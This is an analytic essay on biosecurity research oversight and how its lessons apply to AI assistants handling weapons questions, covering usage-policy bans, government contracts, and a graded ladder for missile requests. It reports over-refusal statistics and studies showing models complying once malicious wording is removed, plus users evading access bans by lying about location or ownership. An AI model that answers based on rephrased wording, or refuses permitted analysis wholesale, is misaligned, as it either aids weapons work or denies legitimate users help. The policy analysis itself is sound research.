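By the time the board saw the flu papers the experiments were over. An earlier report had tried to prevent this. In 2004 the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after its chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve review before they begin, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. It also called for a national advisory board, and the government created the biosecurity board in response. In 2007 the board proposed an oversight system for such research, which waited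 for an official response until the flu dispute, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*

The government issued its first general policy in March 2012, as the dispute was ending. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), a federally funded project got extra scrutiny if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven listed effects. The funding agency then weighed the project's risks against its benefits and reviewed a plan for reducing the risks. The flu experiments would have met both conditions for extra scrutiny.

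In 2013 the US health department added a stricter framework for experiments that could make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Experiments had to meet all seven of its conditions. For example, there had to be no safer way to answer the scientific question, and the virus had to be one that could arise naturally. Epstein calls this last condition the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important, because creating a virus that would never arise naturally adds a danger without protecting against a natural threat.

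A 2014 policy extended oversight to the institutions that do the research. After a series of laboratory accidents that year, the government paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and in 2017 it issued new guidance on reviewing them. In May 2024 it merged these rules into one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Epstein objects that the 2024 text left out the No Blue Sky principle.

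That policy never took effect as planned. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out that the order left it unclear whether the older rules still governed the research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began ending or suspending support for some projects under the order, according to an NIH notice (2025). The deadline passed in September without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing it.

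The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, came more than ten months late and replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that is meant to produce, or risks producing, one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. It has no list of pathogens. If a project might produce one of the outcomes, an outside body reviews it, normally within 90 days, to make sure that it won't. Lead scientists must state in writing whether their project qualifies, and the outside body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project doesn't qualify. A false statement can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years.

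Dropping the list lets the policy cover pathogens nobody thought to name, but it also makes the boundary vaguer. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the broad categories could impede work on infectious disease. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favours tighter controls, thought the policy could be anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how agencies apply it (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

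In mid-November 2026 much of this had not been implemented. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, listed no NIH guidance on the policy, and projects that the agency had flagged earlier remained paused. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue this guidance in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline was either 17 November or mid-January 2027.

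The policy treats computer work much more leniently than laboratory work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a plan to monitor the risks from AI. Anthropic's usage policy is stricter, since it bans designing an agent to be more transmissible even if nobody makes it. The difference makes sense because a funding agency can wait for the laboratory stage, when it will see the proposal, but an AI company may see only the computer work.

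### What carries over to an assistant

The reviewers in these cases had documents to read, knew who the scientists were and had time to deliberate. The biosecurity board spent two days on two manuscripts and could question their authors. Under the 2026 policy, reviewers learn who the key personnel are and can require changes to the experiments, and the institution checks at least once a year that the scientists are following the plan. An AI assistant answers a stranger's message within seconds, and although it can ask what the work is for, it can't check the reply.

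Lists suit AI assistants best, because people can debate them for months and a model can then apply them quickly. The clause on biological agents in Anthropic's policy already resembles the biologists' lists of effects. For weapons questions, the 2012 policy is the better example, because a project had to match both a listed agent and a listed effect. A list of topics alone would cover every question about missiles, but a list that paired missiles with specific tasks, such as writing guidance code or diagnosing a fault from flight data, would not cover the V-2 calculation. The broader 2026 approach suits an assistant less, since a vague category works only if somebody has time to interpret it.

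The 2026 policy's likelihood threshold would also be useful for AI assistants. Under the policy, research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", so an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. An assistant that judged answers by any harm they could conceivably do would refuse almost every question about weapons, because someone could misuse nearly any fact.

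AI assistants can only partly adopt the practice of reviewing research before it starts. A model can decline a request before writing any code, whereas the biosecurity board reviewed the flu papers after the experiments were done. But a model may not see the whole project, as a grant reviewer does, because a user can reveal it in small pieces or split it across sessions. The more deliberate review has to be done by the company, which can spend weeks deciding how its models should treat a type of request.

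The same is true of weighing benefit against risk. Eighteen board members met with the authors, received a classified briefing, and still split two to one over whether a single manuscript was enabling, so it would be odd to expect a model to make that judgement reliably for each message. A company can weigh the benefits and risks of a whole class of requests, such as range estimates from public figures, and give the model the result. The 2013 framework's question about safer alternatives is easier to apply to a single message. For example, a journalist who asks why a rocket failed may need only the usual causes.

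The argument from disparity of risk holds for nuclear and biological weapons, where one mistake could be catastrophic and the people who need the details mostly have other ways to get them. It is a poor guide to conventional weapons, because the harm from one wrong answer is serious but limited, while refusing hinders every analyst and student who asks something similar.

Redaction may work better for an assistant than it did for the journals. *Science* and *Nature* had to print one text for everyone, then find another way to deliver the rest. A model writes a new text for each user and can leave out the dangerous part from the start. For example, it can explain how jamming works without writing code to defeat it. But a user can keep asking the model about what it left out, which a journal's reader can't do. The missing part may also appear elsewhere, as it did in 1979.

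Restricted sharing failed in 2012 largely because nobody would run it. An AI company already has accounts, logs and the ability to give different users different answers, so it can share details selectively, which the biosecurity board had no means to do. Deciding who should get the details is probably harder for weapons questions than it was for flu. Virologists and health officials mostly work for institutions that can vouch for them, but many people who publicly study foreign missiles are journalists, students or hobbyists with nobody to vouch for them.

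## When the answer depends on who is asking

An AI company can learn something about its users before deciding what to tell them. It sees where an account connects from and can ask who owns the organisation behind it. It can sign a contract with a government, or check an applicant's identity and work before loosening its safeguards. Users also say who they are in conversation, though anyone can make such a claim. Any of this information can change how an assistant answers the same weapons question.

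### Bans by region and ownership

Companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, among other countries, can't buy access to Claude, according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Some gained access anyway, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to organisations controlled by those countries, wherever they operate, including any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that the change could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

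Anthropic bans organisations located in or owned from countries such as China because those countries can legally force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The ban applies whatever the organisation asks, so it excludes a scholar at a Beijing institute who wants to know how American analysts count silos as well as an engineer who wants guidance code. Users can't get around the ban by rephrasing a request, but they can by lying about where they are or who owns them.

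The ban did not stop the users in China and Russia whose weapons work Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. It may still have kept many people out, since anyone it turned away left no conversations for Anthropic to find. The company's current usage policy forbids the usual ways around the ban, such as unauthorised resale and services that route other people's requests through consumer subscriptions. Under these rules, Anthropic can close such an account only after finding it.

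Location is also a poor guide to nationality, so Anthropic responded to the June 2026 order on foreign users by shutting off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The export lawyer Bombach points out that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### Exceptions for chosen governments

Governments can get terms that ordinary users can't. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* stated that the company might tailor its restrictions for "carefully selected government entities", and gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what it might allow. The other restrictions, including the one on "the design or use of weapons", still applied. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a low level on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

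Under those terms, an agency could use Claude to assess a rival's missile but not to improve its own. Anthropic's ordinary rules already allow that assessment, so the exception matters more for intelligence work that tracks particular people, which the surveillance rules would otherwise prohibit.

Anthropic decides which agencies qualify by considering whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, what safeguards the agency has and whether it will keep talking to the company. Anthropic also considers how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under, so the decision depends on the government as well as the work.

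The usage policy in force since November 2026 still lets Anthropic agree special terms with "certain governmental customers" if the company judges that the contract's restrictions and the safeguards are adequate to limit the harm. The clause is less detailed than before and mentions neither intelligence analysis nor weapons design. Read alone, it would let the company accept weapons design for a government it trusted.

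Military use of Claude had already gone beyond what the exceptions page described. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists operational planning, simulation and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses, as well as intelligence analysis. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to help identify targets before the strikes on Iran. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make AI reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon did not accept. An ordinary user who asked Claude for help with targeting or with autonomous weapons research would break Anthropic's rules.

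A contract can establish who the customer is and what it may legally do. But most outsiders never see the contract and can't infer its terms from a company's published policy.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes them as deals to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

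Anthropic refused on 26 February because of two uses: mass surveillance of people in the United States, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and wrote that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. Anthropic objected that current models were too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons.

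The dispute is relevant to the line between assessing foreign weapons and helping design them because it tested whether a company can hold a government customer to any limit. Neither refusal, though, concerned assessing foreign weapons or would have stopped the Pentagon from designing a missile.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. In August a federal judge in California threw out one designation, finding it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation under a different, broader law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

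The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. Anthropic had argued that it had no "kill switch", but the court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's motives did not matter because the legal test considers only what the company does.

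On that reasoning, almost any refusal that a company trains into a model, including a refusal to design weapons, could count as a security risk once the Pentagon depends on the model. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, a Lawfare article of 20 November, that the court will probably rehear the case. Unless it does and reverses the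 ruling, the exclusion stands.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day after Anthropic's refusal. Google followed in April. xAI has accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). The Department of War's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies whose models the department will deploy "for lawful operational use", including OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX.

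| Company | Permitted use | Limit on autonomous weapons | Control of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the exclusion | National-security work with two exceptions | None that are fully autonomous | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI |
| Google | All lawful uses | None "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Google, which adjusts them at the government's request |
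| xAI | Any lawful purpose | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that its deal has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Under the deal, OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safety systems, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. The company reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only deal rules out.

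That argument covers a model that flies the weapon but not one that writes its software. Someone could have a model in the cloud write the flight code, as in Anthropic's drone tests, and load the result onto a drone. OpenAI bans weapons design for ordinary users, but the contract language it has published doesn't exclude it, and it is lawful work for a defence ministry. OpenAI's safety systems might still block such requests, but the company hasn't published what they block for this customer.

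The deal is more restrictive about analysis. OpenAI states that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), may not use its services without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that such a provision would also deny the tools, during a war with Iran, to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images. For that reason, he doubted that the contract included it. (Anthropic partly funds a political group that Carson co-founded.) If the contract does include it, OpenAI's arrangement is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's published exceptions, because it excludes the agencies that assess foreign weapons but not the offices that develop American ones.

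The two sides also read "lawful" differently. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) objected that the Pentagon could change the policies the contract relies on. OpenAI answers that the contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force at signing. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the Pentagon directive on testing autonomous weapons, but the clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date.

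Google conceded more. Its contract gives it no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", Tom's Hardware reports, and it must help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google can still choose its projects, and after an internal ethics review it pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

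A defence ministry has reason to want fewer refusals, because its analysts would ask about weapons all day and a model tuned for the public would often refuse to answer. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, released after a lawsuit, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. In the later agreement for classified networks, the text under the same heading is entirely redacted. "Minimal refusal rates" could describe a model that stops refusing to estimate a weapon's range or one that stops refusing everything.

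### Verified access

Verified access means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Anthropic offers it in "select domains" where its automatic blocks interfere with legitimate work. Its usage policy gives two programmes as examples, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences. There may be others, but the policy lists none for people who study weapons. OpenAI's approval rule for national-security work differs from verified access because it adds a check without promising fewer refusals.

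Verification works well in cybersecurity because applicants can show that a system's owner has given them permission to test it. Weapons analysts have no equivalent. China did not authorise Lewis and Eveleth to look for its missile silos, and their work was valuable partly because it didn't depend on China's permission.

A company could check an analyst's employer and publications instead. Eveleth could have applied through the research centre, but a hobbyist with the same skill and satellite images might have no such credentials. Some people would also rather not apply. A reporter investigating their own government's weapons has reason to hesitate before giving an AI company their name and research topic, particularly as Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) states that the company shares what it learns about misuse with authorities where appropriate.

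Even a thorough check can establish only who applied and what they said they would do. A month later, someone else may be using the assistant, or a defence consultant may have taken on a new client.

Analysts don't need much from such a programme, though. The rules already allow most of their questions, so the programme's main benefit would be fewer mistaken blocks. It wouldn't need to unlock guidance code, because estimating range doesn't require it. An impostor who got in would therefore gain little beyond what the rules allow anyone, so a light check, such as a work email address or a few published articles, would be enough. A programme that unlocked design help would need far stricter checks, which analysts would have to pass even though they don't want that help.

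### What users say about themselves

What users say about themselves is the weakest evidence of who they are, but it is often all the model has. The user in the anti-torpedo case posed as a US defence manufacturer. That claim shouldn't have helped even if it had been true, because Anthropic's ban on weapons design applies to American manufacturers too. Applying the same rule to everyone also gives people less reason to lie about who they are.

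Users who claim a fake affiliation take some risk, because Anthropic bans misrepresenting professional credentials and so has a separate reason to close their accounts. This only deters people who expect the company to find out and who would mind losing the account.

Claims that count against the user deserve more belief than claims that help the user. Someone who writes "our rocket veered left after launch" is probably telling the truth about whose rocket it is, since an outside analyst would gain nothing by pretending to own it. Anyone might write "I'm a journalist", but the model can still use that claim to judge what kind of answer would be useful, such as the common reasons why rockets veer. If that answer would be acceptable for any reader, it doesn't matter whether the claim is true. It does matter when the user asks for something the model would otherwise withhold, and an unchecked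 claim is not enough to justify providing it.

### Foreign to whom

The term "foreign weapon" has no fixed meaning for an assistant sold around the world. American missiles are foreign to readers in Taipei and Lagos, and Chinese missiles to a reader in Ohio. If an American company allowed questions only about weapons foreign to the United States, its assistant would help the reader in Ohio study China's silos but refuse to help the readers in Taipei and Lagos study America's.

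People who favour treating countries differently argue that the same guidance program does more harm in the hands of a government that attacks its neighbours, or an unaccountable militia, than in those of an army accountable to courts and voters. Amodei writes of using AI to defend democracies and "defeat our autocratic adversaries". American companies must also obey export and sanctions laws that already distinguish foreign recipients from domestic ones. AI assistance is also more useful than it used to be. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that models a year earlier were not nearly as good at optimising missile software.

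The opposing view is that everyone who asks the same question should get the same answer. The Russian army has its own analysts, so refusing to tell a Russian reader how far a missile flies doesn't keep the information from the army, but it does hinder an independent researcher in Moscow who doubts the defence ministry's figures. State-backed users can afford intermediaries, foreign subsidiaries and their own computers to run open-weight models, while a student usually can't. Restrictions by nationality also affect allies. According to Sumsub's *Anthropic Restrictions Add to Europe’s Tech Sovereignty Debate* (2026), the American order of June 2026 revived a debate in Europe about relying on foreign technology because it covered allies' citizens as well as adversaries'.

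The argument from consequences is persuasive about design support, but it adds little there because Anthropic's ordinary rules already ban weapons design for everyone. It is weak for range estimates and other published facts. Under Anthropic's rules, a user's country matters mainly because of the regional ban, which excludes a whole population, and the government contracts, which give chosen states more than anyone else gets.

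The hard cases are those where skilled analysis contributes to a rival's weapons programme, as the Chinese study of a microwave weapon may have done. A team in Washington could do the same research on a Chinese weapon and present it to the Pentagon. Both are threat assessment on the equal-treatment view, but on the other view it matters that readers of the Chinese briefings might use them to copy or defeat the weapon.

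A company may reasonably decline to work for one side's military and not the other's, but it should say openly that it has chosen a side. If it called the Chinese study weapons design, it would have to say the same of the Washington team's work and that of every institute that works the same way. A published ban on certain countries at least lets users know whether they are excluded. If a model secretly gave some nationalities vaguer answers, the practice would be harder to challenge, because nobody would know about it until testers compared the answers.

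## Writing the distinction as a rule and training a model on it

A developer that wants its model to assess missiles without helping to build them has to write a rule, then train the model to follow it. The rule could require the model to refuse weapons as a topic, trust the user's stated purpose, or judge how much an answer would contribute to a weapon.

### Topic, purpose or contribution

A topic ban is the easiest rule to write and apply, but it blocks analysts along with designers. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 31 public models in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. US Army veterans wrote the questions, choosing ones that soldiers commonly ask and that models were likely to refuse. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7 per cent of them and GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5 per cent. EdgeRunner AI, the company behind the study, builds military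 models and wants them never to refuse. A public model following a good rule would probably refuse some of the questions, so the low scores are not entirely due to over-refusal.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found far fewer refusals when they gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. They had checked the questions by hand to keep out violent content. Most models, then, don't refuse a question merely because it is military, but terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to make Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refuse some of the questions.

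A rule based on stated purpose would refuse fewer analysts, but users can state any purpose they like. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, describe two users who both ask to copy files that probably contain passwords from a company's cloud storage and then erase the access logs. Three leading models refused the request when it began with openly malicious wording and complied when it didn't.

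Models can refuse honest users more often when those users say they are authorised. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests that students made while defending computer networks in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8 per cent of the requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 per cent. The models may have learned that attackers often claim to be authorised.

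A rule about contribution avoids both problems in principle, because an answer provides the same help regardless of who asked or what reason they gave.

### The framework for cybersecurity

Linder and colleagues, most of them at the security company Irregular, published a detailed rule of this kind in February 2026. Cybersecurity experts wrote sample requests and labelled them, ignoring what the user claimed to want. They then looked for pairs of requests that had the same labels but seemed to deserve different answers, and revised the labels until they found no more obvious pairs. The final labels covered five dimensions.

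| Dimension | What the rater judges | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Almost none to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the resulting harm would be | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer displays | Novice to expert with over ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer would improve the user's security | Negligible to essential |
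| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Almost never to routinely |

In one of their examples, a user asks a model to check a private program, and the model's contribution to an attack can rise while the topic stays the same. Looking for syntax errors contributes nothing, and looking for security flaws contributes a little. Writing code to exploit the flaws would be the main technical work of an attack. If the model also found targets and ran the code against them, it would be doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic has drawn a similar line in a released model, Claude Fable 5.1. It may look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its safeguards otherwise block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's.

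The dimensions combine into two estimates. The offensive one is roughly

added harm = increase in the attack's chance of success × harm if it succeeds

The model's contribution to a task and the task's complexity together indicate how much an answer increases an attacker's capability. A model that does most of a job requiring an expert helps a novice attacker greatly, but doing most of a trivial job changes little. If an answer could serve several attacks, the developer can average the estimates for those attacks or use the worst one. To estimate the defensive value, the developer multiplies the benefit of one answer by how often legitimate users need it.

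Each developer writes its own decision tree, based on how much risk it accepts, because the framework has no formula for weighing one estimate against the other. The strictest of the three sample trees allows only low-risk requests with at least a moderate defensive benefit, and Linder and colleagues concede that it would block much legitimate work. In one common kind of medium-risk request, the model would do the main technical work at expert level. Two of the three trees allow such a request if its defensive benefit is significant, but only the most permissive tree allows it if the benefit is moderate.

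The argument for ignoring stated intent is that malicious users hide their real intent, and a model can't reliably infer it from a single request. The framework keeps one weak clue to intent, how rarely legitimate users make that kind of request, but Linder and colleagues warn that many honest tasks are also rare.

The framework has practical weaknesses. The experts based their frequency ratings largely on their own jobs, and they sometimes disagreed about how much expertise a task needs. Nobody has yet built an automatic system to assign the labels, or trained a model on them and measured the result. The framework scores each request separately, so an attacker can split a job into harmless-looking pieces. It also gives the same score to explaining a step and carrying it out, although a company might want to allow only the explanation.

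A developer also has options between simply allowing and simply refusing a request. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a forerunner from 2024, lists three: allow and monitor, allow after checking the user, and refuse and monitor. It recommends some kind of check above a certain level of complexity, on the grounds that undergraduate-level knowledge is easy to find elsewhere.

### What changes for weapons

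Linder and colleagues measure contribution by the remaining workload, meaning how much work an attacker would still have to do after getting the answer. This measure also works well for weapons, but the same amount of code usually leaves a missile builder with more to do than a hacker. A hacker with working code may need little else, and can usually try again within minutes at almost no cost. A missile builder also needs engines, propellant and an airframe, and every test flight uses up a missile.

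Help with fault-finding and realistic simulation should get a higher contribution score for weapons than for hacking, because weapons developers can run fewer tests. A hacker can find many faults by trial and error, but a missile team that misreads its flight data may lose another vehicle and months of work. The group in Yemen already had hardware, so much of its remaining work was software and diagnosis.

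A model rarely has information about a user's hardware, so the framework's rule is to assume the reasonable use to which an answer would contribute most. A flight log makes this judgment easier because it is evidence that the vehicle exists, at least in simulation.

People who protect computer networks often need an attacker's tools to test their own systems, but people who assess foreign missiles hardly ever need guidance code. Offence and defence therefore overlap less for weapons than for hacking, so the line should be easier to draw. The main exception is engineers who build interceptors, and Anthropic's published rules already exclude their design work.

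"Defensive benefit" also needs a broader meaning. The cybersecurity framework defines it as improved security for the user or the user's organisation. By that measure, counting China's missile silos would score close to zero, because the benefit went to the public and to governments. A version for weapons should also count better public knowledge and earlier warning.

Expected frequency is the hardest dimension to fill in. AI companies could measure from their own traffic how often people ask for range estimates or send in flight logs, but they haven't published such figures.

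### Six requests about one missile

Suppose an invented country parades a new short-range ballistic missile, the Corran, then tests it, and someone films a failed flight. The table ranks six types of request about the Corran by how much of a builder's remaining work the answer would do.

| Rung | Type of request | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published facts, such as its stated range | Answer | The facts are easy to find and save a builder no work |
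| 2 | An estimate of its range from photographs and reported figures | Answer, with a margin of error | The builder already knows the range |
| 3 | What it threatens and how defences could respond | Answer, at reduced detail on the weak points of particular sites | The answer informs warning and policy, but a list of gaps could serve an attack |
| 4 | Why the filmed test failed | Answer at reduced detail | The usual causes help an analyst, but a specific remedy could save the builder a test |
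| 5 | Fault-finding, tuning or specifications based on the project's own data | Decline, and offer textbook background | The answer would do scarce engineering work on a real weapon |
| 6 | Guidance software that the missile could run | Decline | The software would be a working part of the weapon |

Rungs 5 and 6 correspond to a live project and runnable output, the two most reliable of the features that separate design from analysis.

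The boundary between rungs 4 and 5 depends on what the user attaches. If the model has only the public film, it can describe what went wrong on screen, list common causes and say how certain anyone can be, but it should not suggest what to change before the next launch. If the user attaches the missile's sensor data, answering would mean diagnosing the fault for the missile's owners.

"Reduced detail" shouldn't mean a vague answer to the engineer's question. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sorted models' answers to ambiguous requests by type and had another model judge whether they were safe. Of the high-level answers that stayed on the original question, 58 per cent were unsafe, slightly more than the 52 per cent of direct answers. When a model turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, only 19 per cent of answers were unsafe. The comparison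 isn't quite fair, because models may give high-level answers to the riskiest questions, but it suggests that a better response at rung 4 is to answer the analyst's question fully. An analyst usually wants to know what the failure implies about when the missile will be ready, and a model can discuss that at length without suggesting a repair.

A stated purpose can still lead to a stricter response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safety policy, under which the model should refuse users who clearly express an intent to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. So someone who says they want to hit a school shouldn't get even a range estimate. Stating a good purpose shouldn't get a user answers at rung 5 or 6, because the model can't check it.

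The ladder works only if the model can identify the vehicle as a missile. A rule that declined every rung 5 request regardless of the vehicle would block much ordinary engineering, such as work on student rockets.

### Stricter rules for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

For nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, a model should start declining lower on the ladder, mainly because the possible harm is so large. To use invented figures, suppose an answer raises the chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in a million. The expected harm is one death. For a missile strike that would kill 20 people, an answer would have to raise the chance by one in 20 to do as much expected harm. A tiny contribution can therefore justify a refusal in the first case but not in the second.

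Uncertainty about uplift also matters more with catastrophic weapons. When nobody can say whether a model helps with one, it makes sense to refuse more than the evidence strictly requires. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model for chemical or biological weapons. The company was not worried that the model would dramatically speed up research on weapons in general.

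Enriched uranium and plutonium are very hard to get, which protects against nuclear weapons even when some knowledge leaks. Biological agents can reproduce, so scarcity gives less protection once somebody has a small amount. The reason for strictness about nuclear weapons is therefore how many people they could kill. The same reason applies to biological weapons, along with their weaker material barriers. Chemical weapons usually kill fewer people than either, but some of them need less specialised equipment than a missile does.

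An assistant can answer questions about arsenals, delivery systems and treaty compliance on rungs 1 to 3 of the ladder. It can estimate how many warheads a country has, how far its missiles can carry them, or roughly how soon it could enrich enough uranium for a bomb. At rung 4, it should discuss the history of a failed programme but not the technical causes of the failure, because another programme could use them to avoid the same mistakes. It should also decline to estimate how well a particular production method would work, even though the same kind of estimate for a missile would fall on rung 2.

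These stricter rules can also block legitimate teaching and research. Yuan and colleagues point out that most high-risk biology questions are dual-use, so refusing everything near the topic would block a large volume of both. This is one reason OpenAI looked for a way to train models to give partial answers.

### From a written rule to a trained model

Developers used to train models for safety mainly by teaching them to either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two questions that asked for the same technical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's model o3 gave the figures in full when the question read like a physics exercise, but refused when the wording was more suspicious. Its training had made its response depend on the request's apparent intent and too little on what the answer contained.

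Newer methods begin with a written specification. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for o1 and o3, developers give a model a request together with the safety policy and tell it to consult the policy before answering. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a second model discards the examples with unsafe answers. The developers then train the model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the requests, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it without seeing it.

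OpenAI's safe-completion method keeps this stage but gives the model three options instead of two. It can answer directly, give high-level guidance that stays within the policy, or refuse and suggest an alternative. OpenAI also rewrote the policy to focus on whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", rather than whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing. An answer can do this by troubleshooting or supplying ideas as well as by giving instructions. OpenAI calls this "meaningful facilitation", and it is close to the contribution rule for weapons.

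A specification for handling weapons questions could consist of the ladder, the reason for each rung and many borderline cases. To train a model on it, a developer needs matched pairs of requests that differ in one feature. In some pairs that feature should change the response, as when two users ask why a rocket failed, but one attaches public video and the other a flight log. In other pairs it shouldn't, as when two users ask for the same range estimate and only one claims to be a professor. A model trained only on unmatched examples may learn to refuse the whole topic or to trust claimed credentials.

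Uppaal and colleagues built 115 sets of this kind for testing, not training. Each has a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous one. A developer could borrow the method to train a model on a rule based on contribution, but would have to vary the substance of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A grader, usually another model, scores the answers against a rubric. With a rubric for weapons, the grader could check whether an answer includes code that a missile could run, names a change to a particular system or interprets data from the user's own project. The rubric should also reward answers that give an analyst an estimate with an honest margin of error. Rule-Based Rewards, an earlier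 OpenAI method, similarly splits a policy into separate clauses to give the model more precise feedback.

Graders are least reliable on ambiguous requests, where the ladder depends on them most. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, the scores from the grader that Uppaal and colleagues used for answers to these requests differed from human ratings by 0.78 points on average, while the human ratings differed from one another by 0.56.

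### Why the reward matters

Safe-completion training gives each answer a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

reward = helpfulness × safety

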